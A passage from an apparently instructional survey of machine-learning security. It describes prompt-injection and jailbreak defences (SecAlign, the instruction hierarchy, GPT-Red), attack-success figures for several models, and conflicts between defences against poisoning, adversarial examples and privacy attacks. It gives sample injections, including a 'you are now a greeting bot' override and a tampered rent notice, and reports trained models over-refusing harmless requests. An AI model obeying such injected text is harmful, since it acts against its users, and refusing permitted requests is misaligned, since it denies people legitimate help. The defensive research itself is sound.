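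Aerni and colleagues then tested five approaches without guarantees. One randomised the probabilities the model reports, and another raised the loss whenever it fell below a threshold. A third resembled PATE without the noise, with a student copying, for each example, only the teachers that hadn't trained on it. The fourth trained a student on synthetic images, and the fifth learned visual features without labels. Aerni and colleagues adapted the attack to each approach and aimed it at deliberately vulnerable images. The adapted attacks revealed about ten times as much leakage as a standard test, and none of the five gave effective protection.

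DP-SGD leaked less than all the alternatives tested at similar accuracy (at least 88%). To reach that accuracy, Aerni and colleagues had to use so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. They note that very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 can require ε above 100 million. With so little noise, DP-SGD has no useful guarantee either, and a better attack might reveal more. Even so, it is a sensible choice for an owner who can't accept the accuracy loss at ε = 2, especially since it needed about as much computation as the least demanding alternatives.

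The study used only CIFAR-10 and didn't test deduplication or the goldfish loss, so it doesn't show how well those methods protect a language model. Tests of these methods can have the same flaw if they report only how often a model reproduces an average passage. VaultGemma's memorisation test also reported an average, but the model's privacy guarantee applies to every sequence in the dataset, including the most unusual one.

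## Training language models to resist hostile text and keep secrets

An attacker can make a language model misbehave with ordinary sentences. The attacker may be a user who tries to get the model to break its rules (a jailbreak), or an outsider who hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model reads while working for someone else (a prompt injection). An e-mail assistant that follows a hidden instruction might forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

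### Why a radius doesn't work for text

For small images, r = 8/255 covers changes that people can barely see. No such limit separates harmless changes to a text from harmful ones. Adding "don't" to "send the file" reverses its meaning, while rewording a whole page may leave its meaning unchanged. An attacker who plants a new instruction doesn't need to keep the text close to an original. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the attacker add an instruction of any length.

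A language model also receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with markers in between, and predicts the next token from all of it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer that runs every program with full control over the machine. Databases had a similar problem when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by keeping commands and user input apart, but a language model has to learn that separation in training.

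### Who may command the model

A policy for text specifies whose instructions the model follows, which requests it refuses and what it may disclose to whom. OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own system message comes first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and last the output of tools, such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this ranking into a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers. For each source i, from the highest rank to the lowest, let Cᵢ be the answers that obey its instructions. Then

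Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants answers under 100 words, the user asks for a reply in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to print the PIN. The first three sources permit only Spanish answers under 100 words that omit the PIN. No such answer can follow the web page's instruction, so the model ignores that instruction.

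Taken literally, the procedure would still have the model follow some injected instructions. If the page contains an instruction to link to a certain shop, the model should add the link, because a short answer in Spanish can include one. Wallace and colleagues close this gap by training the model to ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool.

Even this stricter rule covers only commands. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. An attacker who can edit the notice only has to change the amount, and the agent will pay it without breaking the rule. The rule also depends on correct labels. If a user pastes a hostile e-mail into their own message, the e-mail's instructions are labelled as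 the user's and get the same authority.

### Training on ranked instructions

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples where instructions agree and examples where they conflict. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces with different ranks. The model learned to give the same answer as for the whole request. For instructions that conflict, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message is a request for the main verbs in the user's text. The text contains a statement that the model is now a greeting bot and an instruction to output "Howdy, partner!", and the right answer is "are, output".

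To collect correct responses, the researchers temporarily added a warning not to follow instructions in the text, and discarded the cases where the model followed the injected instructions anyway. They then trained the model without the warning. Resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message, without any training, worked much less well.

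However, the model also refused harmless requests more often, mostly questions about its system message and innocent prompts worded like jailbreaks. A model can satisfy a policy against disclosure by refusing everything, so training has to penalise needless refusals too.

Guo and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a rule that a short program can check, such as "the answer must contain the word kiwi". A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, tries it on the current version of that model and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder to resist because it refines them against a model that keeps improving. Some tasks make permitted requests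 look forbidden. For example, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Leaving out the tasks that penalise refusal gave slightly higher robustness, 95.7%, but lowered the model's helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. When the system message contained safety rules, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Ordinary answers got a little worse, and the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 71% to 66%.

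Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained one, averaging 52. Having a second copy of the trained model check each answer reduced the success rate to 7.1%. An automated attacker that learned from the trained model's responses later succeeded against it more and more often.

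In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

### One SecAlign training pair

StruQ, a defence from 2024, gives instructions and data separate places in the input, with reserved markers between them. Well-written software prevents outside text from producing the real markers, though an attacker can still write something that resembles them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with an injected instruction in the data, using the ordinary loss,

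−ln p(good answer).

Chen and colleagues argue in *SecAlign* that this loss leaves out half of the goal. In a classifier with two classes, making the right answer more likely makes the wrong one less likely. A language model can write so many different answers that the good one can gain probability while the attacker's answer loses very little. SecAlign therefore trains on a pair of answers, as follows:

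1. Take an example from a public fine-tuning dataset. The instruction asks for a Python function for the provided task, and the data says "Determine whether a number is prime."
2. Pick another example at random, such as the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" with the answer "No, dinosaurs are extinct."
3. Add the question to the end of the first example's data.
4. Label the Python function as the good answer and the sentence about dinosaurs as the bad one.
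5. Update the model to prefer the good answer.

Nobody has to write or label anything by hand, because both answers are already in the dataset. The update uses direct preference optimisation, a method developed for training models on human preferences, with the loss

−ln logistic( β × [ ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] ),

where p is the current model's probability for a whole answer, p₀ is the probability before this training and β is 0.1. "Logistic" is the function that turned the spam filter's scores into probabilities.

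Suppose the model starts with ln p = −20 for the Python function and −15 for the dinosaur sentence, which makes the attacker's answer about 150 times as likely as the good one. Neither value has changed yet, so both logarithms in the loss are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. After some updates the two values are −18 and −45. The bracket is now 2 + 30 = 32, and the loss is −ln logistic(3.2), or 0.04. The good answer is now about 500 billion times as likely as the attacker's. StruQ's loss would have depended only on the change from −20 to −18.

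The comparison with p₀ discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Minimising ln p(bad) − ln p(good) alone tends to make the model's answers incoherent. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average ln p of the bad answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to as low as −300.

Chen and colleagues tested two small models with publicly available weights on 208 inputs, each containing an instruction to print "Hacked!". The strongest attack with computer-optimised wording succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. SecAlign didn't lower the quality of ordinary answers, as judged by GPT-4, and it needs little computing because it changes less than 0.5% of the weights.

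Researchers now use similar pairs to train models to follow the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and weights more serious violations more heavily in the loss. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two conflicting instructions for processing a text and runs a small program for each to produce the good and bad answers.

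### When the model ignores its own user

When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B in the Meta-SecAlign study, the share of AgentDojo agent tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. They traced much of the problem to step 3 of the recipe, which always put the injected instruction last. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, and in an agent's input that is often the user's request. When asked about the landlord's notice, a model trained this way returned an empty answer.

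Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data. It also replaces the dataset's answers, which came from an older model, with the model's own answers from before this training, so that it doesn't learn another model's style. The good answer is the model's response to the input without the injection, and the bad answer is its response to the injection alone. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

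| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attack success, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web navigation): tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| SEP (single requests): attack success, fixed attacks | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (single requests): attack success, wording optimised using the weights | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

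SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because a model that completes hardly any tasks also carries out hardly any attacks. The rise in task completion to 84.5% is unusual, because the undefended model often failed to call its tools or called them in endless loops, and the training happened to stop this. On Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model, completion fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

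Training the Llama model to ignore instructions in data made it better, not worse, at rephrasing them. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

Strong adaptive attacks still defeat Meta-SecAlign, as its developers acknowledge. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that one such attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against the defended Qwen3.6-27B, and that SecOPD's training reduced this to 9.0%. SecOPD uses on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities provide a training signal for every token, not just for the whole answer. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 4.7% and 5.5% of the time against the two defences, so that test barely distinguished them.

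### Searching for harder attacks during training

SecAlign prepares its injections in advance, so they don't get harder as the model improves. Adversarial training needs the worst input for the current model. A few gradient steps can approximate this for an image, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can. One standard search method for text takes over 30 minutes per example, or over 5,000 hours for one pass through 10,000 examples.

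*SecPO* (2026) makes the search practical by using language models as attackers. For each training example, an attacker model proposes several injections, the model in training responds to each, and another model judges how far each response obeyed the injection. The trainer keeps the most successful injection, lets the attacker refine it, and then updates the model in training to prefer the good answer. With 32 examples and four proposals each, for instance, one round of the search requires 128 responses and 128 judgements. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. *SecPO* also releases its injections, so other developers can fine-tune on them without repeating the search. This gives significant protection, although the injections no longer adapt to the model in training.

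Continuous adversarial training takes less compute because it skips the search for words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The trainer uses the gradient to change those numbers within a small radius, as in an attack on an image, and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. If two numbers in a token's embedding are 0.40 and −0.20 and the radius is 0.05, the altered values might be 0.45 and −0.25. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) applies this method to large language models and contrasts it with fine-tuning on a ready-made collection of attacks, which doesn't adapt to the current model.

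Latent adversarial training changes the numbers in the network's intermediate layers instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses it against harmful behaviour that survives ordinary safety training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains that both methods require less computation than searching for prompts because gradients can guide the attack directly.

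The radius in these methods does not measure how much a text has changed. The altered numbers usually don't match any real token, so the model trains partly on inputs that nobody could type, and a hostile paragraph may lie far outside the radius of any harmless one. The training can still help if attacks on the numbers and attacks in real text work through the same internal changes, but only tests with real text can show whether it has.

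### Attack and retraining at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies that offer agents search for attacks again with each new model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google keeps attacking successive versions of Gemini and uses the results to make the model more resistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a browser agent, in which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning tries to find weaknesses before criminals do.

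OpenAI expanded this work in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker and several defenders at the same time. In each round, a defender works on a task such as searching the web or writing code, and the attacker may edit one piece of outside content that the defender will read. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the defender follows the injected instructions, unless the edit breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't succeed by doing nothing.

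With only one defender, the attacker tended to converge on a narrow type of attack. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses led to a wider range of attacks. The run used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run.

OpenAI then included the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole types of task, such as coding with tools. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt was below 4%, and none of the contest's human-written attacks worked. These tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products. However, GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so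 a different attacker might succeed more often.

OpenAI reports that in the same contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people did so in 13%. These figures aren't comparable with the sub-4% rate, because they count scenarios in which at least one attack worked, whereas the sub-4% rate is an average over all attempts.

Anthropic also rewards its models for resisting attacks, according to Wallace and colleagues. Results for Anthropic's Claude models show the effect of repeated attempts most clearly. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report tests by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covered tests of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in separate articles, drawing on the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with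 its models.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
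| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rate for 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who can plant text on a hundred web pages can expect a success rate closer to 63% than to 4.7%. The table's rows come from tests with different attackers and tasks, so they don't show steady progress from one model to the next, though the last two rows are directly comparable.

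Anthropic's products also rely on protections other than training. When Anthropic tested its models in a browser against an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% worked once the company had added its improved safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5, which is less resistant, the rates were 13.8% and 1.9%. Adding the safeguards lowered the success rate more than switching from Sonnet to Opus did.

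Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that, across its agent safety tests, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result appears to be for the model inside Anthropic's own software, so the safeguards may have contributed as much as training.

### Who may learn what

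A model that follows instructions only from authorized people can still disclose private information to someone who shouldn't have it. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their e-mail to book a medical appointment and move a dinner reservation. The clinic needs the user's symptoms and date of birth, while the restaurant needs only a name and the new time. A list of secret words can't capture this difference, because sharing the symptoms with the clinic is appropriate but sharing them with the restaurant is a breach of privacy.

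Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the theory into a training method. A structured prompt makes the model reason about which details are appropriate for the task before it answers. Reinforcement learning on invented scenarios then improves this reasoning, and the researchers test the result on separate benchmarks derived from human judgements.

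A simple reward for such training could be the share of necessary details that a message includes, minus the share of forbidden details it includes. If the clinic needs four details and two others are forbidden, a message with all four and neither forbidden one scores 1. An empty message scores 0, so the model can't do well by staying silent. But adding one forbidden detail to the complete message only lowers its score to 0.5, which is still better than sending nothing. An owner who considers any leak worse than a failed booking would need to penalise leaks more heavily.

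Disclosure training covers information that the model receives while in use. Private pretraining addresses a separate problem, memorised training data, by limiting how much any one sequence can influence the weights. It does not protect information in the prompt, so a model pretrained with a strict ε can still copy a password from an e-mail into its reply. Disclosure training may teach a model not to reveal a home address it has memorised, but the address remains in the weights, and someone who has the weights may be able to fine-tune the model to reveal it. Guo and colleagues similarly removed the safety training from a GPT-5 model to use it as an attacker.

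## Enforcing several policies in one model

The example policy for the CIFAR-10 classifier has one line each for poisoning, adversarial examples and membership inference. Each method described so far was designed for one of these threats. An owner who needs protection against all three has to combine defences, which can fail when combined even if each works separately.

### How one defence undoes another

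*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes of conflict between defences. A later defence may overwrite a change that an earlier one made, or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on.

Pruning after adversarial training is an example of overwriting. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to respond to a backdoor trigger. Duddu and colleagues tried it on two small classifiers, one for pictures of clothing and one that judges whether a face belongs to someone under 30. Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of 76.6% on clothing and 37.4% on faces. Pruning afterwards cut these to 46.0% and 0%. Clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on clothing and from 73.4% to 80.3% on faces, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. Changing the settings of the two defences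 didn't solve the problem. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the weights that store the backdoor overlap with those that handle adversarial examples.

Watermarks show the other cause. An owner can train a model to give a chosen wrong answer to any picture with a secret mark, which helps prove ownership if the model is stolen. This watermark is a backdoor planted by the owner. The clothing classifier gave the chosen answer for 99.9% of marked pictures. After fine-tuning on clean images, a standard way to remove backdoors, it did so for 10.2%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

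In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested pairs of defences for conflicts, using limits set in advance. A pair failed if, for example, clean or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points, or watermark accuracy by more than 30. DP-SGD significantly weakened watermarks on all three datasets. A watermark depends on a few unusual examples with large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. Loosening the settings of either defence didn't make the two work together. Changing how the owner verifies the model avoided watermarking's conflict with DP-SGD, but not its conflict with adversarial training.

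### Adversarial examples and privacy

Song, Shokri and Mittal showed in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Adversarial training teaches the network to make the same prediction throughout a box around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the weights.

Suppose a network resists an attack on 95% of its training images but only 50% of other images. An outsider with the weights can attack an image and guess that it was in the training set if the attack fails, and that it wasn't if the attack succeeds. If half the images are from the training set, the guess is right 72.5% of the time. If the same network correctly classifies 100% of its unaltered training images and 87% of other unaltered images, guessing based on whether it classifies an image correctly is right only 56.5% of the time.

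Hayes and co-authors found in 2022 that models generalise worse when adversarial training is combined with DP-SGD, which limits membership inference. The two-word spam filter shows one reason. A spam message that contains "prize" twice has a gradient of length 0.09. If the spammer adds "meeting" four times, the length rises to 3.3. With a clipping limit of C = 1, DP-SGD leaves the first gradient unchanged and cuts the second to less than a third of its length. Adversarial training depends on learning from the altered message, and clipping removes most of what the filter would have learned from it. Raising C would keep more of that gradient but also add more noise.

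According to Duddu and colleagues, however, Bu and co-authors put adversarial training inside DP-SGD without violating its privacy guarantee. The guarantee holds if the trainer alters each image using only that image and the current weights, then clips the altered image's gradient to norm C. Removing one record still changes the sum of gradients by at most C, so ε stays the same.

Wu and co-authors combined DP-SGD with randomised smoothing by averaging the gradients of each image's noisy copies before clipping. If they had clipped four copies separately and added the results, one image could have changed the sum by up to 4C, where C is the clipping bound, and the noise would have had to be four times as strong to give the same privacy guarantee.

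Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found a similar conflict for model inversion. They reconstructed faces from trained face-recognition models and measured how often a separate recogniser identified the right person. The recogniser was right 88% of the time for an undefended 152-layer network. The MID defence reduced this to 39%, and the TL-DMI defence reduced it to 19%.

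Both defences also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Across defences of this type, each one-point reduction in leakage was associated with a drop of 0.31 to 5.4 points in robust accuracy, depending on how much the attacker could change the input. The relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.95).

Torp and colleagues attribute this to "non-robust features", patterns that help a network classify images but that people can't see and small changes can destroy. An attacker can easily fool a network that relies on them, but will struggle to reconstruct a recognisable face from it. To test this, they reversed adversarial training so that the network would rely more on such patterns. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is better evidence than the straight line, because the researchers deliberately changed which features the network used and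 leakage fell as they had predicted.

These results don't carry over to membership inference. Torp and colleagues also trained a network on faces with shuffled labels. It predicted 99.6% of the training labels correctly but only 0.1% of the test labels, so it must have memorised the training set. Model inversion failed on this network. However, an attacker who had the records and their labels would infer membership correctly almost every time, because the network rarely predicts a label correctly unless it memorised that record. A defence against inversion is therefore no substitute for differential privacy. Differential privacy is also no substitute for a defence against inversion if the privacy unit is one image and the training set contains many photographs of the same person.

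### Adversarial examples and poisoning

Some poisoning attacks slightly change many training images. Adversarial training should help against them because it changes the same images by up to r in the most harmful direction, which makes the attacker's faint pattern unreliable. In 2023, Wen and co-authors presented an attack that lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models even when r was at least as large as the attacker's changes. Researchers had come to believe that such poison could do little harm under that condition. The attack makes different classes look alike to the network.

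Backdoors with a visible trigger are a bigger problem. Weng and co-authors found in 2020 that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to them. Suppose the trigger is a white patch with colour values of 255, and r is 8. Adversarial training can darken the patch only to 247, so it stays obvious, but changes of the same size disrupt many of the fainter patterns the network would otherwise use. The patch becomes one of the most dependable clues to the label, so the network learns to rely on it.

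Adversarial training often erases watermarks, which seems to suggest the opposite, but many of those watermarks were unlike a patch. Szyller and Asokan tested one type that hides tiny changes in training images, much like adversarial examples, and another that requires the network to memorise 100 unrelated pictures, which were traffic signs for CIFAR-10. Duddu and colleagues cite work by Thakkar and co-authors in which watermarks survived because their changes were larger than the radius r used in training. The size of the trigger relative to r therefore seems to matter, although none of these studies varied it across all the types of backdoor. An owner who expects patches or pasted objects can't rely on adversarial training to remove them.

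### Poisoning and privacy

Tramèr and co-authors showed in "Truth Serum" (2022) that an attacker who contributes poisoned training data can make the model leak information about other people's records.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a photograph of a cat is in the training set. An ordinary network would recognise the cat either way, so the attacker learns little from its answer. The attacker therefore adds four copies of the photograph labelled "dog". If the correctly labelled original is absent, a network that memorises these copies gives "cat" a probability of almost zero. If it is present, one of the five labels is "cat", so the probability is about 20%. The attack can expose an ordinary image in the same way as the mislabelled ones in Aerni and colleagues' study.

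Differential privacy puts the same limit on membership inference whether or not the training set is poisoned, because its definition applies to every training set. It also bounds the effect of a few poisoned records, so it helps with both policies.

Filtering out poison can weaken the privacy guarantee. Duddu and colleagues state that changing the data before DP-SGD uses up no privacy budget, which is true if the filter judges each record by a fixed rule. But many filters compare records with one another, so adding one record can change the decision about others. If it changes the decision about ten others, two datasets that differed in one record differ in eleven after filtering, and the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 22.

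They also say that any defence applied after DP-SGD adds no privacy loss. This is true only if the later defence doesn't use the private data again. Fine-tuning on a clean sample of the private images, for example, adds to the privacy loss.

### Predicting conflicts with three questions

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computing, so Duddu and colleagues propose a flowchart, DEF\CON, that predicts whether two will work together. It distinguishes defences applied before, during and after training.

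1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, they conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, and are compatible when it changes only a few records or answers, or nothing at all.
2. If they act at different stages, does the first one use a weakness, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the second defence protect against that weakness? If so, they conflict.

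For a watermark followed by fine-tuning against backdoors, the answers are no, yes and yes, so the flowchart correctly predicts a conflict.

Duddu and colleagues score DEF\CON by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs. On eight pairs from earlier research, it correctly identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicting ones, for a score of 90%. They had used earlier research to design the flowchart, so this isn't an independent test. On 30 new pairs, it correctly identified all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicting ones, for a score of 81%. Tuning resolved one of the missed conflicts, which raised the score to 86%.

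The obvious alternative to DEF\CON is to assume that defences are compatible if they act at different stages. That rule scored 40% on the known pairs and 36% on the new ones, and it missed every conflict. It is a weak baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50%.

There is much less evidence on the three attacks in the example policy. Most of the 38 pairs involve watermarks, fairness or methods for explaining a model's answers. Only one pair, adversarial training followed by pruning, combines defences against two of the three attacks, and DEF\CON wrongly predicted that it would work.

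The evaluation also leaves out ten pairs of defences that both act during training, including adversarial training with DP-SGD. The flowchart marks all ten as conflicts. That warning is sensible for two unmodified training methods run one after the other, but Bu and co-authors' method avoids the problem by merging the two.

### What 700 combinations showed

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built software that tests combinations of defences instead of predicting their effects. Of the 35 defences they surveyed, 11 had no public code, four were for tables of data rather than images, and six had bugs they couldn't fix. They integrated 11 of the remaining 14 and ran over 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. They counted a change of less than 2% in any measure as negligible and one of more than 5% as severe.

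The table gives their results for pairs that concern the example policy.

| First defence | Second defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that removes unusual training images | Adversarial training | Both measures improved by more than 5% |
| Adversarial training | Pruning | Conflict |
| Filter that removes unusual training images | DP-SGD | No conflict |
| DP-SGD | Pruning | No conflict |
| DP-SGD | Cleaning each input before classification | Conflict |
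| Adversarial training | Differential privacy at deployment | Conflict |

The first two rows suggest that an owner who wants protection from both poison and adversarial examples should remove the poison before training rather than prune the network afterwards. The second row agrees with Duddu and colleagues' result on different images. The first row is less certain because Sharma and colleagues measured how well the filter separated unusual images from normal ones, not whether a poisoning attack succeeded. It is also hard to see how adversarial training could improve a filter that had already run.

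The privacy rows provide little evidence about the example policy, because Sharma and colleagues used ε = 50. At that setting, one record can multiply the probability of a result by about 5 × 10²¹. Reaching ε = 2 takes much more noise, which could create conflicts that didn't appear in their results.

The order of defences within a stage also mattered. Watermarks survived adversarial training or pruning better when the owner filtered the data before adding the watermark, probably because a filter applied afterwards discards some of the watermarked images as suspicious. The order made no difference when neither adversarial training nor pruning followed, so testing only filtering and watermarking would not have revealed the problem.

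Some results look more like noise than interactions between defences. In one combination of five defences, adding a method that explains the model's answers improved robust accuracy by more than 5%. Such a method doesn't change the model, so it shouldn't affect how the model classifies an altered image.

Sharma and colleagues also contradicted earlier findings on three pairs. For example, Duddu and colleagues had found adversarial training compatible with explanations, but Landseer found a conflict. The studies used different explanation methods, networks and images. An owner should treat Landseer's table as a list of combinations to try first, because the results are sensitive to the setup and all 700 combinations were tested on one small network and one dataset.

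### An order of work

An owner can combine defences in the following order, testing the model against every line of the policy along the way.

1. Set the largest acceptable loss for each measure, as Szyller and Asokan did. Then train one model with no defence and one with each defence alone. Without these, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the combination or from a defence that never worked on this data.
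2. Use DEF\CON's questions to rule out obvious conflicts, such as a watermark followed by backdoor removal.
3. Filter the training data. To test the filter, plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data and count how many poisoned examples survive. Check which rare but legitimate images the filter discards, and whether its decisions about one record depend on others. If they do, include this in the privacy calculation.
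4. Add any watermark now, after filtering.
5. Train on altered inputs inside DP-SGD, starting from a model pretrained on public data if there is one. Afterwards, measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the success of the planted backdoor and membership inference on the most vulnerable records. Include attacks that use altered images, since adversarial training can expose members that way. Calculate ε from the training that actually took place.
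6. Avoid changing the weights after that. If a backdoor turns up and the owner has to prune or fine-tune, repeat all the tests from step 5, starting with robust accuracy. Add the privacy cost of any private data used.
7. Repeat the whole process with several random seeds. If a difference between two combinations is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same one, ignore it.

The example policy requires certificates against five poisoned images, so it needs a different step 3. The owner would train 50 models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. This suits differential privacy fairly well because each image affects only one model. If every model satisfies ε = 2, publishing all 50 still gives ε = 2 for each image.

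Training on generated images produced the best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, but it can break both guarantees. If the image generator learned from all the private photographs, its output contains information about them, and using DP-SGD on that output doesn't protect the originals. One poisoned photograph could also influence the generator and, through it, all 50 models. The owner would need a generator trained only on trusted public images, or a separate private generator for each part.

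Even with the right order, the methods described so far seem unable to satisfy all three lines at once. Abadi and colleagues' network had 67% clean accuracy at ε = 2. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy in the usual test, because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered. That network could therefore reach the required 60% robust accuracy only if an attack succeeded on no more than 7% of test images. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it succeeded on 28%. Splitting the data would make this even harder, since each of the 50 models would learn from only 1,000 images.

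Before dropping a line, the owner should try a smaller budget, such as r = 2/255 instead of 8/255, or a defence at another stage. If that fails, the owner should drop the line whose attacker is least plausible. An owner who took and labelled all the photographs personally has little reason to keep the poisoning line, and one who trains only on published photographs may not need the privacy line.

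If all three attackers are plausible, it makes sense to keep the policy line whose violation is hardest to reverse. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record the way they can correct a wrong label. The owner can then handle the dropped line outside the model, for example by having people review uncertain classifications, and should state in the policy that the model no longer enforces it.

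## What the policies cost in accuracy, data and computing

Each line of the example policy lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy. Using a vote of 50 models to certify predictions against poisoned images lowers it by about 20 percentage points, and DP-SGD at ε = 2 reduced the accuracy of Abadi and colleagues' network by about 13. Researchers have far more data on the loss from adversarial training, but the size of that loss depends on which undefended model they compare against.

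### The gap depends on the reference

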